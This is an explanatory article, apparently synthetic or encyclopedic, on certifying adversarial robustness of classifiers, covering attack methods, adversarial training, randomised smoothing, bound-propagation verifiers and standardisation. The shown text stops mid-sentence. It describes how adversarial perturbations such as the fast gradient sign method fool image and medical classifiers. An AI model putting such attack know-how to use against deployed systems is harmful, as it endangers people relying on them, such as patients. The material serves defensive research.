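# Certifying Adversarially Robust Training: Whether Robustness Certificates for AI Models Can Be Standardised

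## What a robustness certificate is and what it can be about

A robustness certificate is a statement, backed by proof, measurement or audit, that a trained machine-learning model keeps giving the right answer when someone alters its input to mislead it. Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "panda" or "pneumonia" to an input, but people now ask for similar assurances about language models, aircraft systems and products covered by the European Union's AI Act. Mathematicians, cryptographers and regulators use "certificate" for quite different documents, and whether robustness certificates can be standardised depends a good deal on which kind is meant.

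### Adversarial examples

Most modern image classifiers are neural networks. A network receives a picture as a list of brightness values, passes them through many layers that multiply them by numbers called weights and add the results, and produces a score for each label. The label with the highest score is its answer. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the correct labels on many examples, expresses the error as a number called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

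Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested one such network, GoogLeNet, on a photograph of a panda. They shifted the photograph's brightness values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference between the two versions, but the network labelled the altered one a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong output.

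The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the loss to determine whether slightly increasing each brightness value would increase or decrease the network's error. The attacker then moves each value by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the error. The altered image is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where x is the original image and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.

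Goodfellow and his co-authors explained why such a faint change can have such a large effect. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the sum by ε · m · n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ε of 0.007 raises the sum by about 1,050 times the average weight, although no pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel out. For the same reason, training on noisy images gives poor protection against an attack. When Goodfellow and his colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits on randomly perturbed images, they still got between 86% and 90% of adversarial examples wrong.

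### Threat models and norms

No classifier can withstand every change to its input, since an attacker allowed to change anything could replace the picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. A claim of robustness must therefore state a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make. The set usually contains every change up to a certain size, called the radius and written ε. Researchers measure size with a norm, a rule that turns the list of changes to individual input values into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

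The choice of norm affects which changes a certificate covers. If an attacker alters 100 brightness values by 0.01 each, the change has an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 0.1. If the attacker instead alters one value by 0.1, the ℓ2 size is still 0.1, but the ℓ∞ size is ten times larger. For an image of 150,528 values, a guarantee against all ℓ2 changes up to 0.1 covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.00026, because an attacker could alter every value at once.

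A full threat model also states what the attacker knows. Proofs generally assume the worst case, in which the attacker has the model's weights, and evidence from medicine suggests that keeping the weights secret is weak protection. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed a single faint noise pattern against one model that extracts features from tissue images. Adding the pattern to images that were not used to compute it cut the model's accuracy from 97.37% to 12.27%. It also cut the accuracy of a second model, whose weights the attack never used, from 97.23% to 25.52%.

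A small norm is at best a stand-in for "a doctor would read this image the same way". Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used a generative image model to redraw whole X-rays rather than alter individual pixels, searching for versions that a classifier would get wrong. On the task of detecting atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), the classifiers' ability to rank diseased above healthy images fell to between 0.39 and 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of the redrawn images. On the harder task with many diseases, clinicians changed their reading of about a quarter of the images, so some of those may really have shown something different. A guarantee about small ℓ∞ changes covers only the redrawn images, if any, that lie within its radius.

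### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, δ is a change to the image, S is the set of changes the threat model allows, and L is the loss. The inner maximum over δ represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed change that causes the largest loss. 𝔼 averages that loss over the data, and the developer chooses the weights θ that minimise the average. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* stresses that the maximum sits inside the minimum, so the attacker moves second and already knows the weights.

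In practice, the developer takes a small batch of training images and searches for a harmful change to each. The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which takes many small fast gradient sign steps and moves the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the allowed region. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images and moves on to the next batch. With 20 steps per image, as in the tutorial's code, each weight update requires 20 extra forward and backward passes through the network.

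Adversarial training can greatly reduce errors under attack. In the tutorial, a small network that reads handwritten digits misclassified 71% of test images under attacks of ℓ∞ radius 0.1 after ordinary training, and 2.8% after adversarial training. Photographs are harder to defend. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, correctly classified 46% of test images under their strongest attack.

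### Measured and proved robustness

Figures like these come from attacks. Each attack finds one harmful change at a time, so the damage it does is a lower limit on the damage that some allowed change could do. If the attack fails, a better one may still succeed, and there are too many possible changes to try them all. With a radius of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, each of 150,528 values can go down, stay or go up, which makes about 3 to the power of 150,528 possible images. Mądry's group searched for hidden weak points by restarting their attack from 100,000 random places around each of five images, and found no outliers. This is decent evidence about attacks that follow gradients, but it is not proof, and the group acknowledged that isolated and much worse cases might exist.

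Many published defences worked against the attacks of their day until other researchers broke them, often very quickly, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) warned their students in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. For example, blurring the images largely neutralised the noise pattern in the tissue-image attack until Wang's group computed a new pattern that took the blurring into account.

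A proof establishes an upper limit on the damage that holds for every allowed change, including those nobody has thought of. Three ways to obtain such a limit are random sampling, bound propagation and bounding how steeply a network's output can vary. Certified training shapes a network so that the limit is low enough to be useful.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which someone has proved that no change within the radius alters the label. Suppose a model classifies 930 of 1,000 test images correctly, still gets 700 right under attack, and has proofs for 550. Its true worst-case score at that radius is between 550 and 700. Each of the 150 images in between may be safe, with a proof method too crude to show it, or vulnerable to an attack that nobody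 has run. Better attacks and better proofs narrow this range.

### One input or all inputs

Certified accuracy summarises separate results about individual images. Each result establishes local robustness, meaning that every x′ within distance ε of a given input x receives the same label as x. A new input, such as the next patient's X-ray, needs its own calculation. That calculation is likely to succeed if the model scored highly on the test set and the new images resemble the test images.

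Global robustness is a property of the whole model. No useful classifier can give the same label to every pair of inputs within ε of each other, because two inputs on either side of a boundary between classes, for example between images labelled healthy and images labelled diseased, can be arbitrarily close. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a model as globally robust if it never gives two different labels to inputs within ε of each other, but allows it to abstain on one or both. This amounts to a buffer zone at least ε wide between classes. A model that abstains on every input would also meet this definition, so a global guarantee means little without the model's abstention rate.

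### Three kinds of certificate

A hospital might use a network to sort chest X-rays into "atelectasis" and "no atelectasis". The developer has chosen an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, or one brightness step. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites measurements in which perturbations of about that size (0.004) cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans. If the hospital asks for a certificate, it could receive any of three documents.

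A pointwise certificate is a mathematical guarantee about one input. For example, it might guarantee that a network that answers "no atelectasis" for a particular X-ray gives the same answer for every image that differs from that X-ray by at most 1/255 in each brightness value.

A training attestation is evidence of how a model was trained that an outsider can check, such as a signature from protected hardware or a cryptographic proof. It would support a claim like "These weights are the result of running this adversarial training program, with radius 1/255, on this set of 100,000 X-rays."

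An assessor issues a conformity certificate to state that a product meets a written standard or a law. It might read, "On 1 March 2027 we examined version 2.3 of this product and found that it meets the requirements of this standard."

A hospital that holds one of these documents cannot infer either of the others from it. The proof behind a pointwise certificate uses only the finished weights, so it would still be valid if the developer had trained the model on stolen data or with a different program. The proof also does not show that the product has adequate instructions, record-keeping or ordinary accuracy, any of which a standard may require.

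A model can be fragile even if its attestation is honest. Mądry's group trained a network on CIFAR-10 with their own min-max method, and it still misclassified 54% of test images under attack. No pointwise certificate can exist at the attack's radius for an image whose predicted label the attack changed, however faithfully the developer ran the program. The attested program may also differ from the one a standard prescribes.

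What a conformity certificate implies depends on the text of the standard. Some standards could require only an orderly testing process, which a developer can complete without proving anything about any image. An assessor may also examine the finished product and rely on the developer's paperwork for the training history. If a standard required pointwise proofs and an attestation, conformity would imply both, but the proofs would cover only the images in the test set, not those of future patients.

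Even with all three documents, the hospital would not know whether a given diagnosis is correct. As Cullen and colleagues point out, a pointwise certificate bounds the distance to the nearest image with a different label, whether or not the current label is correct.

### What it takes to standardise a certificate

Standardising means fixing enough in advance that two assessors who examine the same model reach the same verdict. They need an agreed claim, test or proof method, and threshold. They also need accreditation, which means that a recognised authority has checked their competence.

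The claim has to name the norm, the radius, the scale of the pixel values and the kind of input. Published radii are not directly comparable. Goodfellow's group used 0.007 for photographs, 0.25 for handwritten digits and 0.1 for CIFAR-10 images, each on a different scale, and the noise pattern for tissue images had a limit of 20. Terminology is closer to being standardised. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines common terms for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, intended as a basis for other standards. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

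Without an agreed method, the same model can pass one assessment and fail another. One of the tissue-image models kept 67.2% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and 12.3% under the stronger attack that Wang and colleagues devised. It would pass or fail a rule requiring "60% accuracy under attack" depending on which attack the assessor ran. Proof methods also differ, and a cruder one certifies the same network on fewer images, but this error understates the network's robustness rather than overstating it.

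The threshold is partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable in a given use, and a carelessly chosen one is easy to meet. For example, a network that answers "no atelectasis" to every input never changes its answer, so a verifier can certify it at any radius. If 95% of the patients in the test set are healthy, its certified accuracy is 95%. A threshold for the hospital would have to fix the mix of cases in the test set or set a separate minimum for diseased patients.

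Accreditation gives outsiders a reason to trust an assessor's signature, but the signature applies to one version of a product on one date, and developers update their models. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it said supports moving AI security to continuous monitoring and updating. Under that approach, an accredited assessor would have to reassess the model, and a standard would need to state how often and after which changes.

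## Certificates from random sampling: randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random sampling to produce a pointwise certificate. It works for a network of any size or design, because the assessor only has to run the network many times and count its answers. Several groups had proposed versions of it before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the largest radius it can guarantee (*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019).

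### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g(x) is the label that f is most likely to give to a copy of x with random noise added to every brightness value. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. A program estimates g(x) by running f on many noisy copies and choosing the most common label.

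A small change to the image hardly moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the vote shares cannot change abruptly. Suppose f gives a noisy copy of x the top label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The answer of g then stays the same for every change whose ℓ2 size is smaller than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity has a 99% chance of falling below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.

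The reason is easiest to see with two labels, A and B. The assessor knows only how often f labels noisy copies of x as A. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates A from B, and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other classifier with the same p_A would lose votes faster. The boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x, and A keeps the majority until the image itself reaches it. With two labels, p_B equals 1 − p_A, so the formula gives exactly this distance.

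Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the assessor has established that p_A is at least 0.99. All other labels together then have a probability of at most 0.01, and the radius is (0.5/2) × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. If the lower bound on p_A were only 0.8, the radius would be about 0.42.

This formula gives the largest radius that can be certified from f's vote shares alone, but real networks are often less fragile than the worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked certified images, they changed the label 17% of the time within 1.5 times the certified radius, and 53% of the time within twice the radius.

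### Sample size and failure probability

No one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the assessor estimates it by sampling. The program first guesses the top label from a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in the original experiments. It then draws a second batch of n copies, originally 100,000, and counts how often the network outputs that label. Using the same batch for both steps would bias the estimate of p_A upward. From the count, the program computes a lower confidence bound on p_A. If the bound is above one half, the program sets p_B to one minus the bound and applies the formula. Otherwise, it abstains.

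The confidence bound depends on a failure probability α, usually 0.001. This is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise makes the bound on p_A, and therefore the radius, too large. Deterministic verifiers have no such chance of error. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, about 9,930 votes for the top label are enough to establish the p_A of 0.99 in the example above. If an assessor certified 50,000 images by smoothing, an average of up to 50 radii could be wrong. α also covers only one attempt. A developer who reruns the program with fresh noise until a borderline image passes is more likely to get a false certificate, so a standard would need to fix the number of attempts as well as n and α.

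The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n votes agree, the best lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, this cap is 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000. A larger σ raises the cap in proportion but makes the images harder to recognise.

### Results on ImageNet

In 2019 smoothing was the only certification method that worked on full-size pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues tested a smoothed classifier on 500 of these pictures. It labelled 67% correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. A classifier smoothed with more noise labelled 12% correctly with a certified radius of at least 3.

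An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could change one brightness value by half the range from black to white, or 100 values by about 13 steps out of 255 each. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, the same budget allows a change of 0.0013 per value, or a third of a step. The hospital's developer chose an ℓ∞ radius of one full step. An ℓ2 certificate for an X-ray of this size and format would need a radius of about 1.52 to cover all changes within that ℓ∞ radius.

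Adversarial training increases certified accuracy if it targets the smoothed classifier. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, searched for image changes that lowered the correct label's average score over a few noisy copies, then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the altered images. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. Standard adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates. The guarantee still comes from the vote after training, not from the training itself.

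Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, found a similar gain with a related method that adds noise inside a vision transformer, a newer type of network. They compared each adversarially trained model with one trained identically except for the attack, because other differences in training can shift certified accuracy by several points. They also showed that an assessor must check where the noise enters. When they added it deeper in the network, after the first layer that mixes information from different parts of the image, training made the model insensitive to it, and accuracy did not fall at any noise level. However, they could not certify any robustness, because they had no limit on how far a change to the image could shift the values at that layer.

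The largest recent gains come from using a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, to clean each noisy copy before a strong existing classifier labels it. The diffusion model sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and returns a distorted image. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that led to especially misleading images and trained the classifier on those images. They reached 74% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 56% at radius 1.5. They tested only 100 images, so the margin of error on the 74% is eight or nine points either way.

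No single noise level suits every radius. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured an existing diffusion-based system with 10,000 copies per image. With σ = 0.5, it certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 2, which is above the cap of 1.60 for that noise level. With σ = 1, it certified 24.0% at radius 2 but only 47.8% at radius 0.5. Sun's group therefore added a second network that picks σ for each image. They smooth and certify this network too, since an attacker could otherwise change the noise level instead of the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their failure probabilities add up. Some earlier methods with adjustable noise recorded the regions they had already certified, so each certificate depended on the images tested before it, and two assessors who tested the same images in different orders could have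 disagreed.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii. Each group tested its own selection of images, and most used different models or noise levels for different radii.

| | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 56% | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
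| Sun and colleagues, 2025 (σ chosen per image) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Much of the work in 2026 has aimed to reduce computation rather than raise accuracy. The best smoothed classifier tested in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) had a certified accuracy of 51.6% at radius 0.5, on 2,048 images. Sun and colleagues measured 64.4% for a system with the same kinds of diffusion model and classifier, the same σ and the same number of copies. The gap probably comes from the choice of images, the exact models or the way each group prepared the images, since the formula cannot explain it. A standard would have to specify all three.

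### What smoothing costs

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on one graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculated in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 images at that rate takes more than 1,500 hours. The runs are independent, so an assessor can spread them over many cards, as Cullen and colleagues note, but this shortens the wait without reducing the total computing. A developer who had to recertify after every update would have to repeat that computing each time.

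The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a hospital that certifies that version but runs the original network on its X-rays has no guarantee. Smoothing also reduces accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that a classifier common in diffusion-based systems labels 88.6% of ImageNet images correctly on its own. Sun and colleagues measured 74.4% for a smoothed system built on a classifier of this kind, with σ = 0.5 and no attack.

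Everyday predictions need far fewer copies than certificates do. With 100 copies, the original smoothed classifier took 0.15 seconds per image, but it abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the program abstain with a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The certificate remains true, but in the hospital, a doctor would have to read those X-rays unaided.

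Smoothing also works poorly when the base classifier was trained only on clean images, unless something removes the noise first. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, tried to avoid both training on noisy images and most of the runs of the network. They treat the network as roughly linear near the image, calculate how noise would spread through it, and sample from the resulting approximate distribution of answers. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, this made certification up to 494 times faster. The confidence bound covers errors in sampling from the approximate distribution, so an assessor would also need evidence that this distribution matches the real network's votes before relying on the radius.

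### The limit in high dimensions

Smoothing gives weak guarantees against ℓ∞ changes to large images, and a different type of noise would not help much. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved this for the whole family of ℓp norms with p above 2, of which ℓ∞ is the extreme case. Suppose that some noise distribution protects every possible base classifier against all ℓp changes up to size ε, whenever the top label leads the runner-up by more than δ in vote share. For inputs with d values, at least 99% of the noise components ηᵢ must then satisfy

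$$\mathbb{E}[\eta_i^2] \;\ge\; c\,\varepsilon^2\, d^{\,1-2/p}\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta^2}$$

where c is a constant. For ℓ∞ the power of d is 1, so the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to the number of input values, and its standard deviation in proportion to the square root of that number.

The proof starts from the fact that the noise has to hide every change the attacker may make. Otherwise, some base classifier could tell noisy copies of the altered image from noisy copies of the original and change its vote. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift all d values by ε at once, a change of ℓ2 size ε√d, so the noise has to be wide enough to hide a shift of that size.

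Research on ℓ∞ attacks often allows changes of 8 brightness steps. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about 12.2 to cover all such changes. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, derived a matching limit on the radius. For a wide class of distributions that add independent noise to each value, the largest ℓp radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), or 1/√d for ℓ∞. Certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d, as in the hospital's case, is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do.

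There are two partial ways around the limit. The theorem applies to methods that must work for every base classifier, and *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) suggests collecting information about the particular classifier beyond its vote shares. One existing procedure of this kind certifies larger radii but is 100 times slower. Cohen and colleagues also pointed out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. If an image has twice as many pixels in each direction, averaging every block of four halves the noise, so σ and the ℓ2 radius can both double. Since √d also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same instead of shrinking. This argument fails for details that averaging would erase, such as a finding a few pixels wide on an X-ray.

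### Proxy certificates

Two proposals from 2026 reduce the computation that smoothing needs by replacing the guarantee for each input with one that holds on average over many inputs. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from a single run. They compare its predictions with real votes on a separate set of images and subtract a safety margin, chosen so that the result is too high for only a small, fixed fraction of images. After about 100,000 images, the method has saved as much computation as the training used. Its guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the images used to set the margin, but images altered by an attacker do not.

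Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed a method, called a proxy certificate, that does allow for altered inputs. The assessor collects a few hundred unlabelled images like those the system will meet in use and runs the full smoothing certificate on each at a chosen radius. The proxy test needs much less computation. It adds noise to an image once, runs the network once, and approves the image if the network's confidence in its label exceeds a threshold. The harmful mistake is to approve an image that the full certificate would reject, so the assessor sets the threshold as low as possible while ensuring that this rarely happens.

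The method guarantees that the false-approval rate is at most α on average. This rate is the share of all future inputs for which an attack within the radius changes the label and the proxy still approves. The group used α = 5%. Since an attacker can also try to push up the proxy's approval rate, the assessor must aim for a rate below α on clean images. With σ = 0.5, the target is about 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.4% for a radius of 0.5 and 0.08% for a radius of 0.75. The assessor would need at least 1,200 images to establish a rate as low as 0.08%.

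On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy approved 56.1% of images and the full certificate approved 70.1%. At radius 0.5, the figures were 29.0% and 54.7%. The proxy needed one run per image instead of 1,950. Both methods used another 50 runs to find the label by vote, so the total fell from 2,000 to 51. Running the full certificate on every image that the proxy rejects makes up the shortfall, but at radius 0.14 the whole process is then only 2.4 times faster than ordinary smoothing.

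A certifying body that accepted proxy certificates could reassess a model after each update, and a hospital could check every X-ray as it arrived. The rule would also be easy to write, since "at most 5% false approvals" resembles the defect limits inspectors use for manufactured goods.

In exchange, the body would give up any assurance about individual patients. In ordinary smoothing, α is the chance of an unlucky draw of noise, and it applies to each image no matter who chose it. A proxy certificate instead uses α for the share of inputs on which it may be wrong, and those errors can all fall on the same group. If 5% of the hospital's patients have atelectasis, an attacker could turn all of those diagnoses into an approved "no atelectasis" without exceeding the 5% limit. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not choose which original images the system receives, so it would not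 cover someone who looks for a vulnerable X-ray and submits an altered version.

The body could reduce the danger to diseased patients by setting a separate limit for each diagnosis. The assessor would then need labelled images, and at radius 0.5 at least 244 of them would have to show atelectasis. A hospital with different patients would need a new calibration.

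## Certificates from bound propagation, and training that makes them possible

Smoothing gives weak guarantees when an attacker may change every pixel slightly, the threat model the hospital's developer chose. Bound propagation handles such ℓ∞ changes directly. A verifier (a program that tries to prove or refute a robustness property) uses the network's weights to calculate limits on its outputs over all allowed inputs at once. The resulting pointwise certificate has no failure probability, and it applies to the network itself, so the hospital need not run a vote over noisy copies. However, the limits are often too wide to prove anything unless the developer trained the network with them in mind.

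### Interval bounds

The verifier works with the margin, the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival label. If the lowest possible margin against every rival is positive, no allowed change can alter the label.

A typical network alternates between linear layers, which take weighted sums of their inputs and add constants, and ReLUs (rectified linear units), which replace negative values with zero. Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks a lower and an upper bound on every value the network computes. If the inputs to a linear layer have midpoints c and can deviate from them by up to r, its outputs have midpoints Wc + b and can deviate by up to |W|r. Here W is the table of weights, b is the list of constants, and |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A ReLU then turns a range from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u). The verifier repeats these steps until it reaches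 the margin, which takes little more computation than running the network twice.

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one margin m:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad m = h_1 + h_2 - 0.9$$

For the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 1.0 and the margin is 0.3. Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, so x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4 and x₁ + x₂ between 0.8 and 1.2. The ReLUs change nothing because neither range goes below zero. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 0 + 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the verifier cannot certify the input.

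The network is in fact robust here. h₁ falls to 0 only if x₂ is 0.5, and h₂ falls to 0.8 only if x₂ is 0.3, so the two cannot happen together. Interval bounds do not capture this because they let h₁ and h₂ vary independently. The error tends to grow with every layer, and in a deep network the final range can be too wide to be useful.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds each number by a linear function of the input instead of a constant. In the small network, x₁ − x₂ is never negative within the allowed range, so h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ and h₂ equals x₁ + x₂. The margin is then (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 0.9. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving 2x₁ − 0.9. The lowest margin is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the verifier can certify the input.

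Larger networks also contain unstable ReLUs, whose input can be negative or positive. The graph of such a ReLU bends, so no single line matches it, and CROWN encloses it between two lines. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of its input range, and the lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, where they put CROWN inside a cryptographic proof, set out the calculation step by step. To find a lower limit on the margin, the verifier starts with the formula for the margin and works backwards through the network:

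1. At a ReLU layer, it replaces each ReLU with one of its lines. It uses the lower line if the ReLU has a positive weight in the formula so far and the upper line if the weight is negative.
2. At a linear layer, it replaces each value with the weighted sum that produces it.
3. At the input, it has a guarantee of the form m ≥ a · x + d, and it works out the smallest value of the right-hand side over all allowed inputs:

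$$a \cdot x_0 \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i| \;+\; d$$

In the small network, a is (2, 0) and d is −0.9, which gives 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.9 = 0.1 again. To draw the two lines for a ReLU, the verifier needs the range of that ReLU's input, so it must first do the same backward calculation for every earlier layer. This makes CROWN much slower than interval bounds on a large network, although its running time grows only polynomially with the number of ReLUs.

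The slope of the lower line can decide whether an input is certified. If ε rises to 0.14, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.08 to 0.48, and the first ReLU becomes unstable. The lowest margin computed is then −0.18 with a slope of 0 and 0.02 with a slope of 1, so only the slope of 1 certifies the input. A later version of the method, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent.

### Branch-and-bound

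Choosing better slopes does not help with the upper line, which is fixed. Suppose the same two ReLUs feed a second margin, h₂ − h₁ − 0.5, which is also 0.3 for the original input. Because h₁ has a negative weight in this margin, the verifier has to use the upper line for h₁, which at ε = 0.14 lies up to 0.07 above the true value. The lowest margin it computes is −0.02.

The verifier can remove this error by treating the two sides of the bend separately. If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, h₁ equals x₁ − x₂, and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.02. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₁ is zero, and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.22. Both lower bounds are positive, so the verifier can certify the input.

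Branch-and-bound repeats this procedure. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into two cases, calculates bounds for each, and splits again any case it has not yet decided. It stops when it has proved every case or found an input that changes the label. A verifier is complete if it always reaches one of these results when given enough time. IBP and CROWN are incomplete on their own because they may end without an answer. The leading complete tool, α,β-CROWN, processes many cases at once on a graphics card and uses the condition that defines each split to tighten the linear bounds.

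Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 unstable ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds usually settle most of these cases early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Deciding whether a harmful change exists is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large group of problems with no known fast general method.

A test that Edoardo Manino built for the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) shows why. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how he turned logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and it has a solution if some assignment of values meets all the conditions. The network has one input per variable. One output reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold,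 and the other rules out inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The network can therefore produce a forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A complete verifier that was always fast would quickly solve all such puzzles, which are a standard example of an NP-complete problem.

### Why most networks resist proof

Adversarial training produces networks that withstand attacks but are almost impossible to certify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained one on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. It correctly classified 73.3% of test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A complete verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images. At a radius of 8/255, it certified none. An assessor would have no practical way to narrow the gap between the two percentages at 2/255.

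The problem also affects easy tasks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a handwritten-digit classifier that kept 99.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.1. They tried to verify ten test images, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, and verified none.

Neither ordinary nor adversarial training rewards a network for being easy to analyse. Both adjust the weights according to the loss at particular inputs, so a network can rely on large positive and negative contributions that cancel out. A bound that does not account for the cancellation becomes very wide. The network can also have many unstable ReLUs, each of which a verifier may have to split into two cases.

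In the small network, two ReLUs give a margin of 2x₁ − 0.9 throughout the allowed region at ε = 0.1. A network with a single ReLU, h = ReLU(2x₁), and a margin of h − 0.9 gives the same outputs there. Interval bounds fail to certify the two-ReLU network, but for the single-ReLU network they put h between 1.0 and 1.4 and prove a margin of at least 0.1. Certified training steers a network towards weights like those of the single-ReLU network.

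### Training on bounds

Adversarial training approximates the worst-case loss from below, through attacks, and certified training approximates it from above, through bounds:

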